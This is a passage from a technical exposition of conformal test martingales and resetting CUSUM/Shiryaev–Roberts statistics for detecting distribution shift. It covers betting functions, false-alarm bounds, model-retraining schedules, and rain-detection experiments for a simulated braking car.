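Now suppose that rain gives the p-values the density $f(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$. The chance of a p-value below $x$ is then $\sqrt{x}$, so 10% of them fall below 0.01 and half fall below 0.25. The matching bet is the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Under this density $-\log p$ has an exponential distribution with mean 2, and the average gain is

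$$\log 0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 \approx 0.307$$

per observation, equivalent to multiplying the wealth by 1.36. Since $\log 20$ is about 3.0, wealth that starts at 1 reaches 20 in about 10 observations.

That figure is only a rough guide. The gain from a single observation has a standard deviation of 1, so the total gain over ten observations has a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 3.2. Wealth also tends to jump well past the threshold, by an average of 1 in log terms in this example, which makes the mean waiting time $(3.0 + 1)/0.307$, or 13 observations. If the braking car's frames were independent, that would be 13 frames, or about two-thirds of a second.

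In fine weather $-\log p$ has mean 1, and the average change is

$$\log 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 \approx -0.193$$

per observation. After 100 ordinary observations, the gambler typically has about four billionths of the starting wealth, all of which a later shift has to make good before the alarm can sound.

The wrong $\varepsilon$ can be expensive. The table gives the growth rates in log terms for three choices, with the same rain as before.

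| $\varepsilon$ | Payoff at $p = 0.01$ | Payoff at $p = 1$ | Break-even p-value | Rate without a shift | Rate in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −1.40 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | +0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.005 | +0.09 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, wealth shrinks even in the rain, because the bet pays only on very small p-values and the rain produces too few of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, wealth grows, but it takes about 32 observations instead of 10 to reach 20.

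### Averaging over ε

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman avoided having to choose by averaging the wealth over all values of $\varepsilon$:

$$M_n = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^n \varepsilon p_i^{\varepsilon - 1}\,d\varepsilon.$$

This is called the simple mixture. It amounts to dividing the starting wealth equally among many accounts, one for each $\varepsilon$, and never moving money between them. An average of fair games is fair, so the mixture is still a test martingale. After a shift, the accounts with a suitable $\varepsilon$ outgrow the others and soon hold most of the money.

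The mixture reaches a given wealth only slightly later than the best single account. By a standard approximation to the integral, its wealth is about $\varepsilon^*\sqrt{2\pi/n}$ times the best account's, where $\varepsilon^*$ is that account's setting. After 100 observations in the rain, with $\varepsilon^* = 0.5$, the mixture has about an eighth of the best account's wealth. Since the natural log of wealth grows by 0.307 per observation, the mixture is about seven observations behind.

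The mixture also keeps much more of its wealth when there is no shift, because the accounts with $\varepsilon$ near 1 hardly bet. The average of $-\log p$ should then be 1 in the long run, and if it is exactly 1, the wealth after $n$ observations is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$. For 9,298 observations this gives 0.013. Fedorova and colleagues ran the simple mixture on a data set of that size after shuffling it, which makes any data set exchangeable, and the final wealth was about 0.01.

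On the same number of ordinary observations, the single bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would typically fall to about $10^{-780}$. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the value then stays at zero however large the later payoffs are. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) recommends avoiding this by adding up the logarithms of the payoffs.

Volkhonskiy and colleagues use the word "mixture" differently. They average the power bets over $\varepsilon$ separately at each observation. This produces one fixed betting function, which, unlike the other kind of mixture, cannot favour whichever $\varepsilon$ has worked so far. It gave the longest delays of the four betting functions in their experiments.

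### Shifts that a bet on small p-values misses

A power bet gains only from small p-values, even after averaging over $\varepsilon$. Unfamiliar observations can also have large p-values, though it seems natural to expect them to look strange and have small ones. Fedorova and colleagues give the example of ideal shapes distorted by random noise that fades over time. The later observations are cleaner than the earlier ones, so their nonconformity scores are lower and their p-values cluster near 1.

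An autoencoder could have the same difficulty in fog. If fog turns most of the picture into smooth grey, the network may reconstruct it more accurately than a sharp street scene. Suppose the p-values then follow the mirror image of the earlier density, $f(p) = 0.5\,(1-p)^{-0.5}$. The shift is as large as in the rain example, and the right bet would gain 0.307 per observation. The power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ loses 0.386, exactly twice its loss in fine weather. The simple mixture doesn't grow either, because all its accounts with $\varepsilon$ below 1 lose money.

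Some shifts cannot be detected with any betting function. If fog and fine weather produce the same distribution of scores, the p-values remain uniform after the change, so no bet against uniformity has an expected gain. Detecting such a shift requires a different score.

### Estimating the density of past p-values

Since the best betting function is the density of the p-values, Fedorova and colleagues proposed estimating that density from past p-values and using the estimate as the betting function. They called the result a plug-in martingale. It is fair because each bet depends only on earlier p-values, and it can grow when p-values concentrate anywhere between 0 and 1.

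They used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each past p-value and adds the curves up. Near 0 and 1, part of each curve falls outside the interval from 0 to 1, so the estimate is too low there. To correct this, they added the reflections $-p$ and $2 - p$ of every p-value $p$ to the sample, fitted the density to the enlarged sample, cut off everything outside the interval, and rescaled the rest to have area 1.

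Vovk describes a simpler version with a histogram. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $B$ equal bins and put $C$ dummy p-values into each. If $n$ real p-values have arrived and $n_i$ of them fell in bin $i$, the payoff for a new p-value in that bin is

$$\frac{C + n_i}{C + n/B}.$$

With no data, the payoff is 1 everywhere, so the bet leaves the capital unchanged. With $B = C = 10$ and 30 of the first 100 p-values in the lowest bin, the payoff in that bin is $40/20 = 2$.

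Fedorova and colleagues proved that the plug-in martingale's long-run growth rate is at least as high as that of any fixed betting function that is positive and continuous. The proof assumes that the distribution of p-values converges to one with a positive, continuous density, and that the density estimate converges to that density.

They tested the method on two data sets. One contained 9,298 handwritten digits from US postal codes, which were already known not to be exchangeable, and the other contained 6,435 small patches of a satellite picture. They scored each example by dividing its distance to the nearest example with the same label by its distance to the nearest example with a different label.

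| Data, in original order | Simple mixture | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{8}$ |
| Satellite patches | $5.6 \times 10^{2}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ |
| First 1,000 satellite patches | 0.013 | $3.74 \times 10^{15}$ |

On the digits, the best power bet was already close to the true density, and the plug-in's extra flexibility reduced its martingale value by a factor of about 50. The satellite p-values had a second peak away from zero, where the power bets lost money. After 1,000 patches, the mixture gave no evidence of a shift, while the plug-in gave overwhelming evidence.

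Vovk's histogram version bet on p-values from 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company. These p-values were too large, becoming more common towards 1. The final wealth was 100.50, compared with 0.00841 after shuffling the data. Other settings gave up to 3,446.75, but Ville's inequality applies only if the settings were fixed before seeing the results. None of these martingales detected the change before the 650th absence.

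The plug-in also has a weakness in monitoring. The growth theorem applies to p-values with one stable distribution, but a change point produces two. Suppose 20 post-shift p-values in a row fall in the lowest of ten bins, with $C = 10$. If they are the first 20 in the stream, the payoff for that bin rises to $30/12 = 2.5$. If 1,000 evenly spread p-values come before them, the payoff rises only to $130/112$, or 1.16.

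Volkhonskiy and colleagues therefore estimated the density from only the last 100 p-values. They also tried estimating it beforehand from an example stream containing a typical change, then keeping it fixed. This shortened the delays, but the designer needs some idea of what the shift will look like.

### The Simple Jumper

A gambler can also adapt by moving money between a few fixed bets. The 2003 work already included such a scheme, which let $\varepsilon$ change over time and placed no bet in some rounds. Vovk reports that on the handwritten digits the gambler's capital reached $4.71 \times 10^{18}$ with this scheme, compared with $2.18 \times 10^{10}$ for the simple mixture.

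Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, used a much simpler descendant called the Simple Jumper. Its betting functions are straight lines,

$$g_c(p) = 1 + c\,(p - 0.5), \qquad c \in \{-1, 0, 1\}.$$

The line with $c = -1$ bets on small p-values, the line with $c = 1$ bets on large ones, and $c = 0$ means not betting. The procedure is:

1. Divide the starting wealth equally among three accounts, one for each $c$.
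2. Before each observation, take a fraction $J$ of every account, pool it, and share it out equally. Vovk and colleagues set $J = 0.01$.
3. When the p-value arrives, multiply each account by its payoff $g_c(p)$.
4. Add up the three accounts to get the current wealth, and go back to step 2.

Redistributing the pool leaves total wealth unchanged and each payoff is fair, so the whole procedure is a test martingale. It also keeps some money in every account in case the p-values start to shift in a different direction.

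The Simple Jumper is cautious because its payoffs all lie between 0.5 and 1.5. In the rain example, the account with $c = -1$ would grow by about 0.11 per observation, a little over a third of the best possible rate. In fine weather it would lose only 0.045, compared with 0.193 for the matching power bet. *Enhancement of prediction algorithms by betting* (2021) describes an even safer variant, the Mean Jumper, which averages several Simple Jumpers with different values of $J$. A jumper with $J = 1$ divides its money equally among its accounts before every bet, so their gains and losses cancel and its wealth is always exactly 1. An average of four jumpers that includes this one therefore never falls below a quarter.

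Vovk and colleagues tested the Simple Jumper on wine quality ratings. They trained models to predict the ratings of white wines, held out 1,100 white wines for calibration, and then fed in 1,599 red ones. The wealth reached about $10^{70}$ when the score was the rating minus a random forest's prediction. It grew more slowly when the score was the absolute value of that error, and in one of three runs it stopped growing at around observation 2,000, by which time about 900 of the wines in the calibration set were red.

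The most relevant result for monitoring inputs without labels used a score that ignored the ratings and measured the distance to the nearest training wine. Over 1,000 simulations with 1,000 calibration wines, the wealth passed 100 after a median of 29 red wines. The median was 70 when the score was the random forest's signed prediction error and 222 when it was the absolute error.

The expected payoff of the line $g_c$ depends on the p-values only through their mean, so if a shift leaves the mean at 0.5, no line has a positive growth rate. Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the Simple Jumper may therefore miss a shift that changes only the variance of the p-values. For example, a shift that makes some observations very strange and others unusually typical can produce p-values with a Beta(0.3, 0.3) distribution, which is concentrated equally near 0 and 1. On such p-values, the line with $c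 = -1$ loses about 0.09 per observation, twice its loss on uniform p-values. A power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gains 0.29 because many of the p-values are small.

Hallberg Szabadváry's solution is to replace the line with a curve. The quadratic bet

$$g(p) = 1 + c\,(6p^2 - 6p + 1)$$

pays the most at both ends when $c$ is positive and in the middle when $c$ is negative. With $c = 1$ it gains about 0.27 per observation in this example. Higher-degree polynomials respond to finer features of the distribution, but combining several degrees in one bet requires an account for every combination of settings, and the number of accounts grows exponentially with the number of degrees. Hallberg Szabadváry therefore also proposes an approximation that adjusts each degree separately, so that the cost grows only in proportion to the number of degrees.

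## Detecting a change by resetting the bet, 2005 to 2021

A gambler's losses during a quiet period delay the detection of a later shift. Between 2005 and 2021, researchers addressed this by resetting the bet, at first only after an alarm and later whenever it was losing. Resetting removes the bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but there is still a bound on the average run length.

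### Restarting after each alarm

*A Martingale Framework for Concept Change Detection in Time-Varying Data Streams* (Ho, 2005) was the first paper to use conformal martingales to find change points. The observations were labelled examples, and the nonconformity score came from a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the examples on either side. The gambler used the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.92$. When the wealth reached a threshold $\lambda$, the method declared a change and started again from that point in the stream.

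One simulated stream had 100,000 examples and a change after every thousand. A flat boundary in ten dimensions determined the labels, each change moved the boundary to a new random position, and 5% of the labels were wrong. The method detected more than 95% of the changes at every threshold Ho tried. Raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 100 increased the share of genuine alarms from 82% to 100% but lengthened the delays.

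This roughly agrees with Ville's inequality. With a threshold of 4, the probability of a false alarm after each restart is at most 25%, so there are at most $0.25 + 0.25^2 + \dots = 1/3$ false alarms per change on average. If the method finds every change, at least three-quarters of its alarms should be genuine.

The other streams used existing data sets. One had 15 changes in 14,800 examples, and the mean delay at $\lambda = 20$ was 31 examples, with two false alarms. In a stream of handwritten digits, Ho changed which three digits appeared. With $\lambda = 10$, the method detected the three changes after 45, 99 and 62 digits and raised one false alarm.

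Ho also tried a second rule, which sounds the alarm when the wealth moves by at least $t$ in a single step. It produced fewer false alarms in the simulations, but its theoretical justification is weak. Ho's bound on the false-alarm probability, which is 8.7% with $t = 1.5$ and 1,000 observations, assumes that the wealth before the jump is 1. However, the smallest p-value that Ho's derivation allows, 0.001, raises a wealth of 1 by only 0.6. A jump of 1.5 can only happen once the wealth has reached about 2.5, a case the bound does not cover.

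Restarting only after an alarm does not help a gambler whose wealth shrinks before any alarm occurs. With $\varepsilon = 0.92$, wealth typically falls by a factor of about 30 over 1,000 ordinary observations, which is tolerable when changes come every thousand observations. After 100,000 ordinary observations, it would typically be about $10^{-147}$ of its starting value.

### A floor under the wealth

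Volkhonskiy and colleagues stopped the losses from piling up. Their detector works as follows:

1. Fit the scoring function to 200 in-distribution observations and freeze it.
2. Score each new observation and compute its randomised p-value $p_n$ by ranking it among all the scores in the stream so far. The 200 training observations do not take part in the ranking.
3. Starting from $C_0 = 0$, update the logarithm of the wealth, but never let it fall below zero:

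$$C_n = \max\bigl(0,\; C_{n-1} + \log g_n(p_n)\bigr).$$

4. Sound the alarm when $C_n$ reaches a threshold $h$.

The resetting procedure is Page's CUSUM with the log payoff of a bet in place of the log-likelihood ratio. A gambler who has lost money in a quiet period starts the next observation with one unit again, so earlier losses don't make a late shift harder to detect.

Because the floor keeps wealth from falling below one unit, the process is no longer a test martingale. For example, what Volkhonskiy and colleagues call the constant bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 when $p$ is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. A gambler who starts at the floor has 1.5 units after a small p-value and one unit after a large one, since the floor restores the lost half unit. The average is 1.25 units, so the game favours the gambler even without a shift. Ville's inequality therefore does not apply, and Volkhonskiy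 and colleagues state that "the theoretical validity is lost". A false alarm is certain on an endless stream. Eight p-values below 0.5 in a row are enough to raise wealth above 20, for instance, and any given eight have a 1 in 256 chance of that.

They therefore set the thresholds by simulation. They counted an alarm as false if it came before the change point, so "5% false alarms" means that 5% of runs raised an alarm in the 100 or 200 observations before that point.

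### Delays on simulated Gaussian data

The simulated observations were normal with variance 1, and their mean rose from 0 to 1, 1.5 or 2. The conformal detectors used two scores, the average distance to the seven nearest training observations and a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio was the observation's density under a guessed post-change distribution divided by its density under the pre-change distribution, whose mean was estimated from the training set.

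For comparison, Volkhonskiy and colleagues ran a CUSUM using the exact form of both distributions. They also built what they called oracles, which used the fact that the data were normal with variance 1 but did not use the true means. The table gives mean delays at 5% false alarms.

| Detector | Mean rises by 1 after 100 | Mean rises by 1 after 200 | Mean rises by 2 after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bet, likelihood-ratio score | 14.0 | 13.2 | 5.2 |
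| Constant bet, nearest-neighbour score | 33.5 | 31.3 | 6.9 |
| Density learned beforehand, likelihood-ratio score | 15.2 | 14.1 | 5.0 |
| Density of last 100 p-values, likelihood-ratio score | 33.1 | 30.1 | 9.0 |
| Mixture bet, likelihood-ratio score | 132.6 | 151.6 | 11.4 |
| CUSUM oracle, knowing only the family | 61.6 | 37.8 | 10.1 |
| CUSUM knowing both distributions | 6.1 | 6.2 | 2.3 |

The conformal detector needed 14 observations to detect a change, while the oracle, which was given the distribution's family, needed 62. The conformal detector's own assumptions help explain this, since only its false-alarm control works without any about the distribution. Its score used the normal family and the right variance, and its prior for the post-change mean was centred on 1, the exact size of the smallest change. The oracle's priors for both means were centred on 0, so they gave a fall and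 a rise equal probability. The constant bet also assumed that p-values would become small.

The nearest-neighbour score used no information about the family or the direction of the change. Its lead over the oracle was smaller and depended heavily on the length of the quiet period. After 100 ordinary observations, the delays were 33.5 for the score and 61.6 for the oracle, and after 200 they were 31.3 and 37.8. The score started with 200 training observations, while the oracle had to estimate the pre-change mean from the stream. This difference may not explain the lead, because Volkhonskiy and colleagues found practically the same results when they also gave the oracles the training set. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the oracle's large gain from 100 extra observations in the stream.

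The choice of bet mattered as much as the choice of score. With the same likelihood-ratio score, the mixture bet took more than twice as long as the oracle to detect the smallest change. Contamination of the ranking by post-change scores probably contributed to the delay. If the change occurs at observation 100, then 133 observations later more than half of the scores in the ranking come from after the change, and new ones look ordinary. A run that misses the change early on may then take a very long time to detect it, which raises the mean delay.

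The delays look too short for the stated false-alarm rate. A 5% chance of an alarm within 100 observations corresponds to an average run length of about 2,000. For a shift of one standard deviation, the classical approximation $\log \gamma / D$ then gives a delay of about 15 observations for the fully informed CUSUM, rather than the reported 6. Doubling the quiet period at the same 5% should add about 1.4 observations, but the reported delay barely changed. Perhaps the simulations counted false alarms more leniently than the definition implies. If so, the comparison between detectors is more reliable than the absolute delays.

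### A new gambler at every observation

The guarantee that Volkhonskiy and colleagues lacked came from Vovk, who studied two statistics built from the wealth $M_n$ of a conformal test martingale that never reaches zero. (Vovk also points to a forerunner from 1990, a CUSUM based on ranks by David McDonald.)

The ratio $M_n / M_i$ is the wealth at time $n$ of a gambler who entered the game just after observation $i$ with one unit and copied every bet since. Imagine that a new gambler enters before each observation. The conformal CUSUM statistic is the wealth of the richest gambler, and the conformal Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the wealth of all of them together:

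$$V_n = \max_{0 \le i < n} \frac{M_n}{M_i}, \qquad R_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{M_n}{M_i}.$$

Neither requires keeping track of the separate gamblers, because

$$V_n = \max(1, V_{n-1})\, g_n(p_n), \qquad R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\, g_n(p_n),$$

with $V_0 = R_0 = 0$. The table shows both for the constant bet and four p-values.

| $p_n$ | Payoff | Single gambler $M_n$ | CUSUM $V_n$ | Shiryaev–Roberts $R_n$ |
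|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.69 | 2.25 | 6.56 |

The process $C_n$ of Volkhonskiy and colleagues is $\log V_n$ with negative values set to zero, so their alarm at level $h$ is the conformal CUSUM alarm at $c = e^h$.

The guarantee is that, if the alarm sounds when either statistic reaches $c$, the average run length is at least $c$. The proof begins with the Shiryaev–Roberts sum. Every observation brings one new unit into the game, and every bet is fair, so without a shift

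$$\mathbb{E}[R_n \mid p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}] = 1 + R_{n-1}.$$

The sum therefore grows by exactly 1 per observation on average, and $R_n - n$ is a martingale that starts at 0. (It can be negative, so it is not a test martingale.)

Let $\tau$ be the first time at which $R_n \ge c$, and stop the game at $\tau$ or after $m$ observations, whichever comes first. Stopping a martingale at a bounded time leaves its mean at 0, so

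$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\min(\tau, m)}] = \mathbb{E}[\min(\tau, m)].$$

The sum is never negative and is at least $c$ whenever $\tau \le m$. The left side is therefore at least $c\,\mathbb{P}(\tau \le m)$, which gives

$$c\,\mathbb{P}(\tau \le m) \le \mathbb{E}[\min(\tau, m)] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

If the alarm is certain to sound eventually, $\mathbb{P}(\tau \le m)$ approaches 1 as $m$ grows, so $\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge c$. If it is not certain, $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ is infinite and the bound still holds. The same bound holds for the CUSUM statistic. The richest gambler never has more than all the gamblers together, so $V_n$ reaches $c$ no earlier than $R_n$ does.

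A bound on early alarms follows from the same inequality, as in the proof in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. Since $\min(\tau, m)$ is at most $m$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\tau \le m) \le \frac{m}{c}.$$

A threshold of $c = 2{,}000$ keeps the chance of a false alarm within 100 observations below 5%, whatever the data and the bet. The floor thus removes the guarantee for an endless stream but leaves a useful one for a limited period. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas later proved that the detection delay with these statistics can be of the order of the square root of the average run length.

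A similar bound holds when the period isn't fixed in advance. If the monitor runs until some time $\sigma$ that depends only on the p-values so far, the same argument gives $\mathbb{P}(\tau \le \sigma) \le \mathbb{E}[\sigma]/c$. Ramdas shows that a detector can satisfy the fixed-period bound and still violate this one. Suppose $c = 10$ and a coin toss at the first observation decides whether the alarm sounds at a random time from 1 to 5 or at time 20. The chance of an alarm by any fixed time $m$ is at most $m/10$. But an observer who sees the coin can watch for five observations in the first case and only one in the second. This observer watches for three observations on average and hears an alarm half the time, more than the 30% that the stronger bound allows.

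### Repeated alarms

If the gamblers all start again after each alarm, the average gap between false alarms is at least $c$. Vovk proves that false alarms also make up at most a fraction $1/c$ of all observations in the long run, and shows that the bound on the average gap is not enough by itself to prove this.

The counterexample, with $c = 10$, is a detector whose $k$-th gap is $9k^2 + 1$ observations with probability $1/k^2$ and a single observation otherwise. Every gap has a mean of 10, but the probabilities $1/k^2$ have a finite sum, so only finitely many long gaps occur and the alarm eventually sounds at every observation. Vovk's proof rules this out for the conformal statistics by forcing an alarm after some large number of observations, which caps the gaps so that a law of large numbers applies.

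### Choosing the threshold by simulation

For the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, the average run length is close to $c$, and would equal $c$ if the sum never overshot the threshold. The CUSUM statistic is smaller, so its average run length can be much longer than $c$, and using $c$ as the threshold makes the detector slower than necessary.

A designer can find a better threshold by simulation, without any knowledge of the data. When there is no shift, the p-values are independent and uniform whatever the distribution of the observations, so the designer can generate uniform random numbers, feed them to the chosen bet, and record how often the statistic crosses each level.

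In some cases the classical theory already has the answer. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, considered a designer who has a guess at the distributions before and after the change. The designer uses the likelihood ratio as the score and a betting function that converts each p-value back into the likelihood ratio it would correspond to if the guess were right. For a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean rises from 0 to $\mu$, this function is

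$$g(p) = \exp\left(\mu\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p) - \frac{\mu^2}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. With $\mu = 1$, a p-value of 0.01 pays 6.2 and a p-value of 0.5 pays 0.61.

They proved that, without a shift, the resulting wealth has exactly the same probability distribution as the wealth of a classical gambler who knows the pre-change distribution, so thresholds worked out for the classical CUSUM can be reused. If the classical gambler is wrong about that distribution, the false-alarm rate can change. A wrong guess by the conformal gambler slows detection but leaves the false-alarm rate the same.

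In a simulation with 1,000 observations before the change and 1,000 after it, the conformal gambler's wealth at first grew like the classical gambler's, then slowed as the new distribution became the norm in the growing calibration set. For observations with only two possible values, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman proved that the gap between the two gamblers stays moderate for on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ observations after a change that follows $N$ ordinary ones. If the change follows 10,000 ordinary observations, that is on the order of 100.

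### When to retrain a model

*Retrain or not retrain* turned these statistics into a procedure for deciding when a deployed model needs retraining. Vovk and colleagues trained on white wines and then fed in red ones. As a control, they instead fed in 1,599 more white wines after the calibration set, and the wealth drifted downwards.

They also ran the two resetting statistics in the simulations that measured how soon the Simple Jumper's wealth reached 100. The table gives the median number of red wines before each alarm.

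| Score | Wealth reaches 100 | CUSUM reaches $10^4$ | Shiryaev–Roberts reaches $10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Signed error of a neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error of a random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Absolute error of a random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error of support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |

In the last row, at least a quarter of the runs never raised an alarm under any of the rules.

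The resets made hardly any difference here because the quiet period was only the 1,000 calibration wines. The Simple Jumper's wealth typically falls by a factor of about 50 over 1,000 ordinary observations, so it must grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100 after the change. A CUSUM threshold of $10^4$ requires about the same growth.

The difference is large after a long quiet period. In simulations with a million uniform p-values, the Simple Jumper's median wealth was $10^{-1720}$. Each bet multiplies its wealth by at most 1.5, so even if every bet paid the maximum, it would need almost 9,800 observations to bring the wealth back up to 100. With the same payoffs, the CUSUM statistic would need at least 23 observations to reach a threshold of $10^4$.

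Vovk and colleagues therefore combined a plain martingale, for changes soon after deployment, with a resetting statistic for later ones:

1. Choose a target lifespan for the model, such as a million observations.
2. Divide the training data into three equal parts. For each part, train a copy of the model on the other two and use the held-out part as the calibration set. (The model that serves users trains on all the data.)
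3. Run a conformal test martingale for each part, first through the held-out part in random order and then through the live stream.
4. Retrain when two of the three wealths reach 100.
5. Also retrain when two of the three resetting statistics reach a second threshold.

In the variable schedule, the resetting statistic is Shiryaev–Roberts and the second threshold equals the target lifespan. In 100,000 simulations of one such statistic with a threshold of a million, the mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, slightly above the threshold because the statistic overshot it. The standard deviation was 1.123 million and the median was 0.781 million. A quarter of the alarms came within 320,000 observations, not far below the $m/c$ bound of 32%.

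The spread is too large for anyone to plan the retraining in advance. The simulation also followed a single statistic, whereas the schedule waits until two of three have raised an alarm. If the three were independent and had waiting times like those in the simulation, the second alarm would come after about five-sixths of the single statistic's mean time. But they share a live stream, so they are not independent, and the true figure could differ.

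The fixed schedule suits an operator who wants to retrain on a set date, or earlier only if there is strong evidence of a change. It uses CUSUM, with a threshold chosen so that each statistic has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm within the lifespan. For a lifespan of a million, simulation gave a threshold of 400,000, which 820 of 100,000 simulated runs reached. The $m/c$ bound would require a threshold of 100 million, 250 times higher, to guarantee the same 1%.

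The chance of an unnecessary early retraining is at most 3%. Each of the three wealths has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03. An alarm requires two of them to reach 100, so its probability is at most half of that, or 1.5%. The same calculation adds at most another 1.5% for the CUSUM statistics.

Both schedules are weak between the early and late stages. By observation 10,000 the plain martingale has lost nearly all its wealth, but the CUSUM threshold of 400,000 is set for a run of a million observations. An appendix proposes a CUSUM threshold of $4n$ at observation $n$, which at observation 10,000 is 40,000, a tenth of the fixed one. Its simulated false-alarm probability over a million observations was also below 1%. It is the most sensitive of the three rules from about observation 1,000 to observation 100,000, and Vovk and colleagues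 suggest that it could replace the other two.

All these error rates rest on the assumption that the stream is exchangeable until the change. To avoid breaking exchangeability for irrelevant reasons, Vovk and colleagues recommend collecting new observations in batches of reasonable size and shuffling each batch before testing it. This is easy with wines, but it would delay an emergency braking system, which has to act before a batch of frames can be collected.

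## The first alarms for driving systems, 2020

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors for the braking car that process each frame as it arrives. Both use a neural network to reduce each camera image to a nonconformity score. They then rank that score against a fixed calibration set and bet on small p-values with the simple mixture martingale. One detector computes several p-values from every frame, while the other combines one p-value from each of the last few frames.

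### Several p-values from one frame

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image into one code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a probability distribution over codes, so it can draw several codes for the same image and rebuild a slightly different picture from each. For a frame $z_t$, the VAE detector works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ codes and decode them into reconstructions $z'_1, \dots, z'_N$.
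2. Score each reconstruction by its squared error $\|z_t - z'_k\|^2$, and rank the score among the calibration scores to get a p-value $p_k$.
3. Compute the simple mixture $M_t$ from these $N$ p-values alone.
4. Feed its logarithm to a CUSUM, and sound the alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta).$$

Wealth resets at each frame, which starts a new game of $N$ bets, and only the CUSUM $S_t$ accumulates evidence across frames. The constant $\delta$ pulls $S_t$ back towards zero in fine weather. If the bets were fair, $\delta$ would be unnecessary because $\log M_t$ would already be negative on average, but Cai and Koutsoukos used values from 5 to 18.

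They argue that the $N$ reconstructions are exchangeable, so an in-distribution frame gives independent, uniform p-values. But all $N$ reconstructions are of the same frame, so if the network reconstructs it badly, all $N$ errors are large. About one in a hundred ordinary frames has a p-value of 0.01 or less. If ten reconstructions all have a p-value of 0.01, $M_t$ is about 180 million.

Something similar happened in one of their fine-weather runs, when the car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE could not reconstruct accurately and the p-values fell until the sign was out of view. The CUSUM prevents such a brief drop from triggering the alarm. With $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 156$, one of their settings, an alarm would require about 12 consecutive frames as bad as the one in the example.

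### One p-value from each of the last N frames

The other detector uses deep support vector data description (SVDD), a network trained to map ordinary images to points close to a fixed centre $c$. The score is the squared distance from the centre, $\|\phi(z_t) - c\|^2$, where $\phi$ is the network. SVDD cannot generate variations of an image, so each frame gives a single p-value.

Neighbouring frames are correlated, so Cai and Koutsoukos expected a martingale running over the whole video to keep growing even in fine weather. They therefore computed the simple mixture $M_t$ from only the last $N$ p-values, assuming that frames this close together differ only by random noise and are thus exchangeable. They used no CUSUM, and the alarm sounds when $\log M_t$ exceeds $\tau$. With $N = 5$ and $\tau = 9$, five p-values in a row slightly below 0.01 are enough to trigger it.

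### The braking test

Cai and Koutsoukos used the 8,160 images from the distance network's training as the proper training set and collected another 2,040 for calibration. They then simulated 200 approaches to the stationary car. The rain setting started between 0 and 10 and rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame for part of each approach. It stayed below 20 in 108 approaches and went higher in the other 92, reaching at most 60.

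The table gives two threshold settings for each detector and each $N$, with the quicker one first. Every setting detected all 92 shifts.

| Detector | $N$ | False alarms in 108 episodes | Mean delay (frames) | Median run time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 2 or 0 | 17.9 or 19.8 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 or 0 | 18.7 or 19.3 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 2 or 0 | 17.6 or 18.5 | 75.2 ms |
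| SVDD | 5 | 2 or 1 | 15.1 or 20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 1 or 0 | 14.4 or 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 1 or 0 | 12.0 or 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

SVDD with a 20-frame window performed best, detecting the rain after an average of 13.3 frames (two-thirds of a second) with no false alarms. By then the rain setting had typically risen to no more than 27.

SVDD was also much faster, because it runs its network once per frame whatever the window length, while the VAE detector has to produce $N$ reconstructions. With $N = 20$, the VAE detector could not keep up with the braking car's camera, which produces a frame every 50 milliseconds, although Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that all the run times are well below the interval between frames.

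Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a self-driving controller on roads painted with misleading marks. The detectors raised an alarm in every run with these marks, including the roughly one-third in which the car did not crash. Cai and Koutsoukos left open how to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

### How much the false-alarm counts prove

Cai and Koutsoukos chose $\tau$ and $\delta$ by searching for settings with a mean delay below 25 frames, and they do not mention using separate episodes for this search. If they searched on the same 200 episodes, the results are somewhat optimistic.

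The test is also small. At 95% confidence, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2.7% per episode after zero false alarms in 108 episodes, and as high as 5.7% after two. If each episode lasts about seven seconds, the 108 episodes add up to 13 minutes of driving, which is too little to rule out a false alarm every four minutes.

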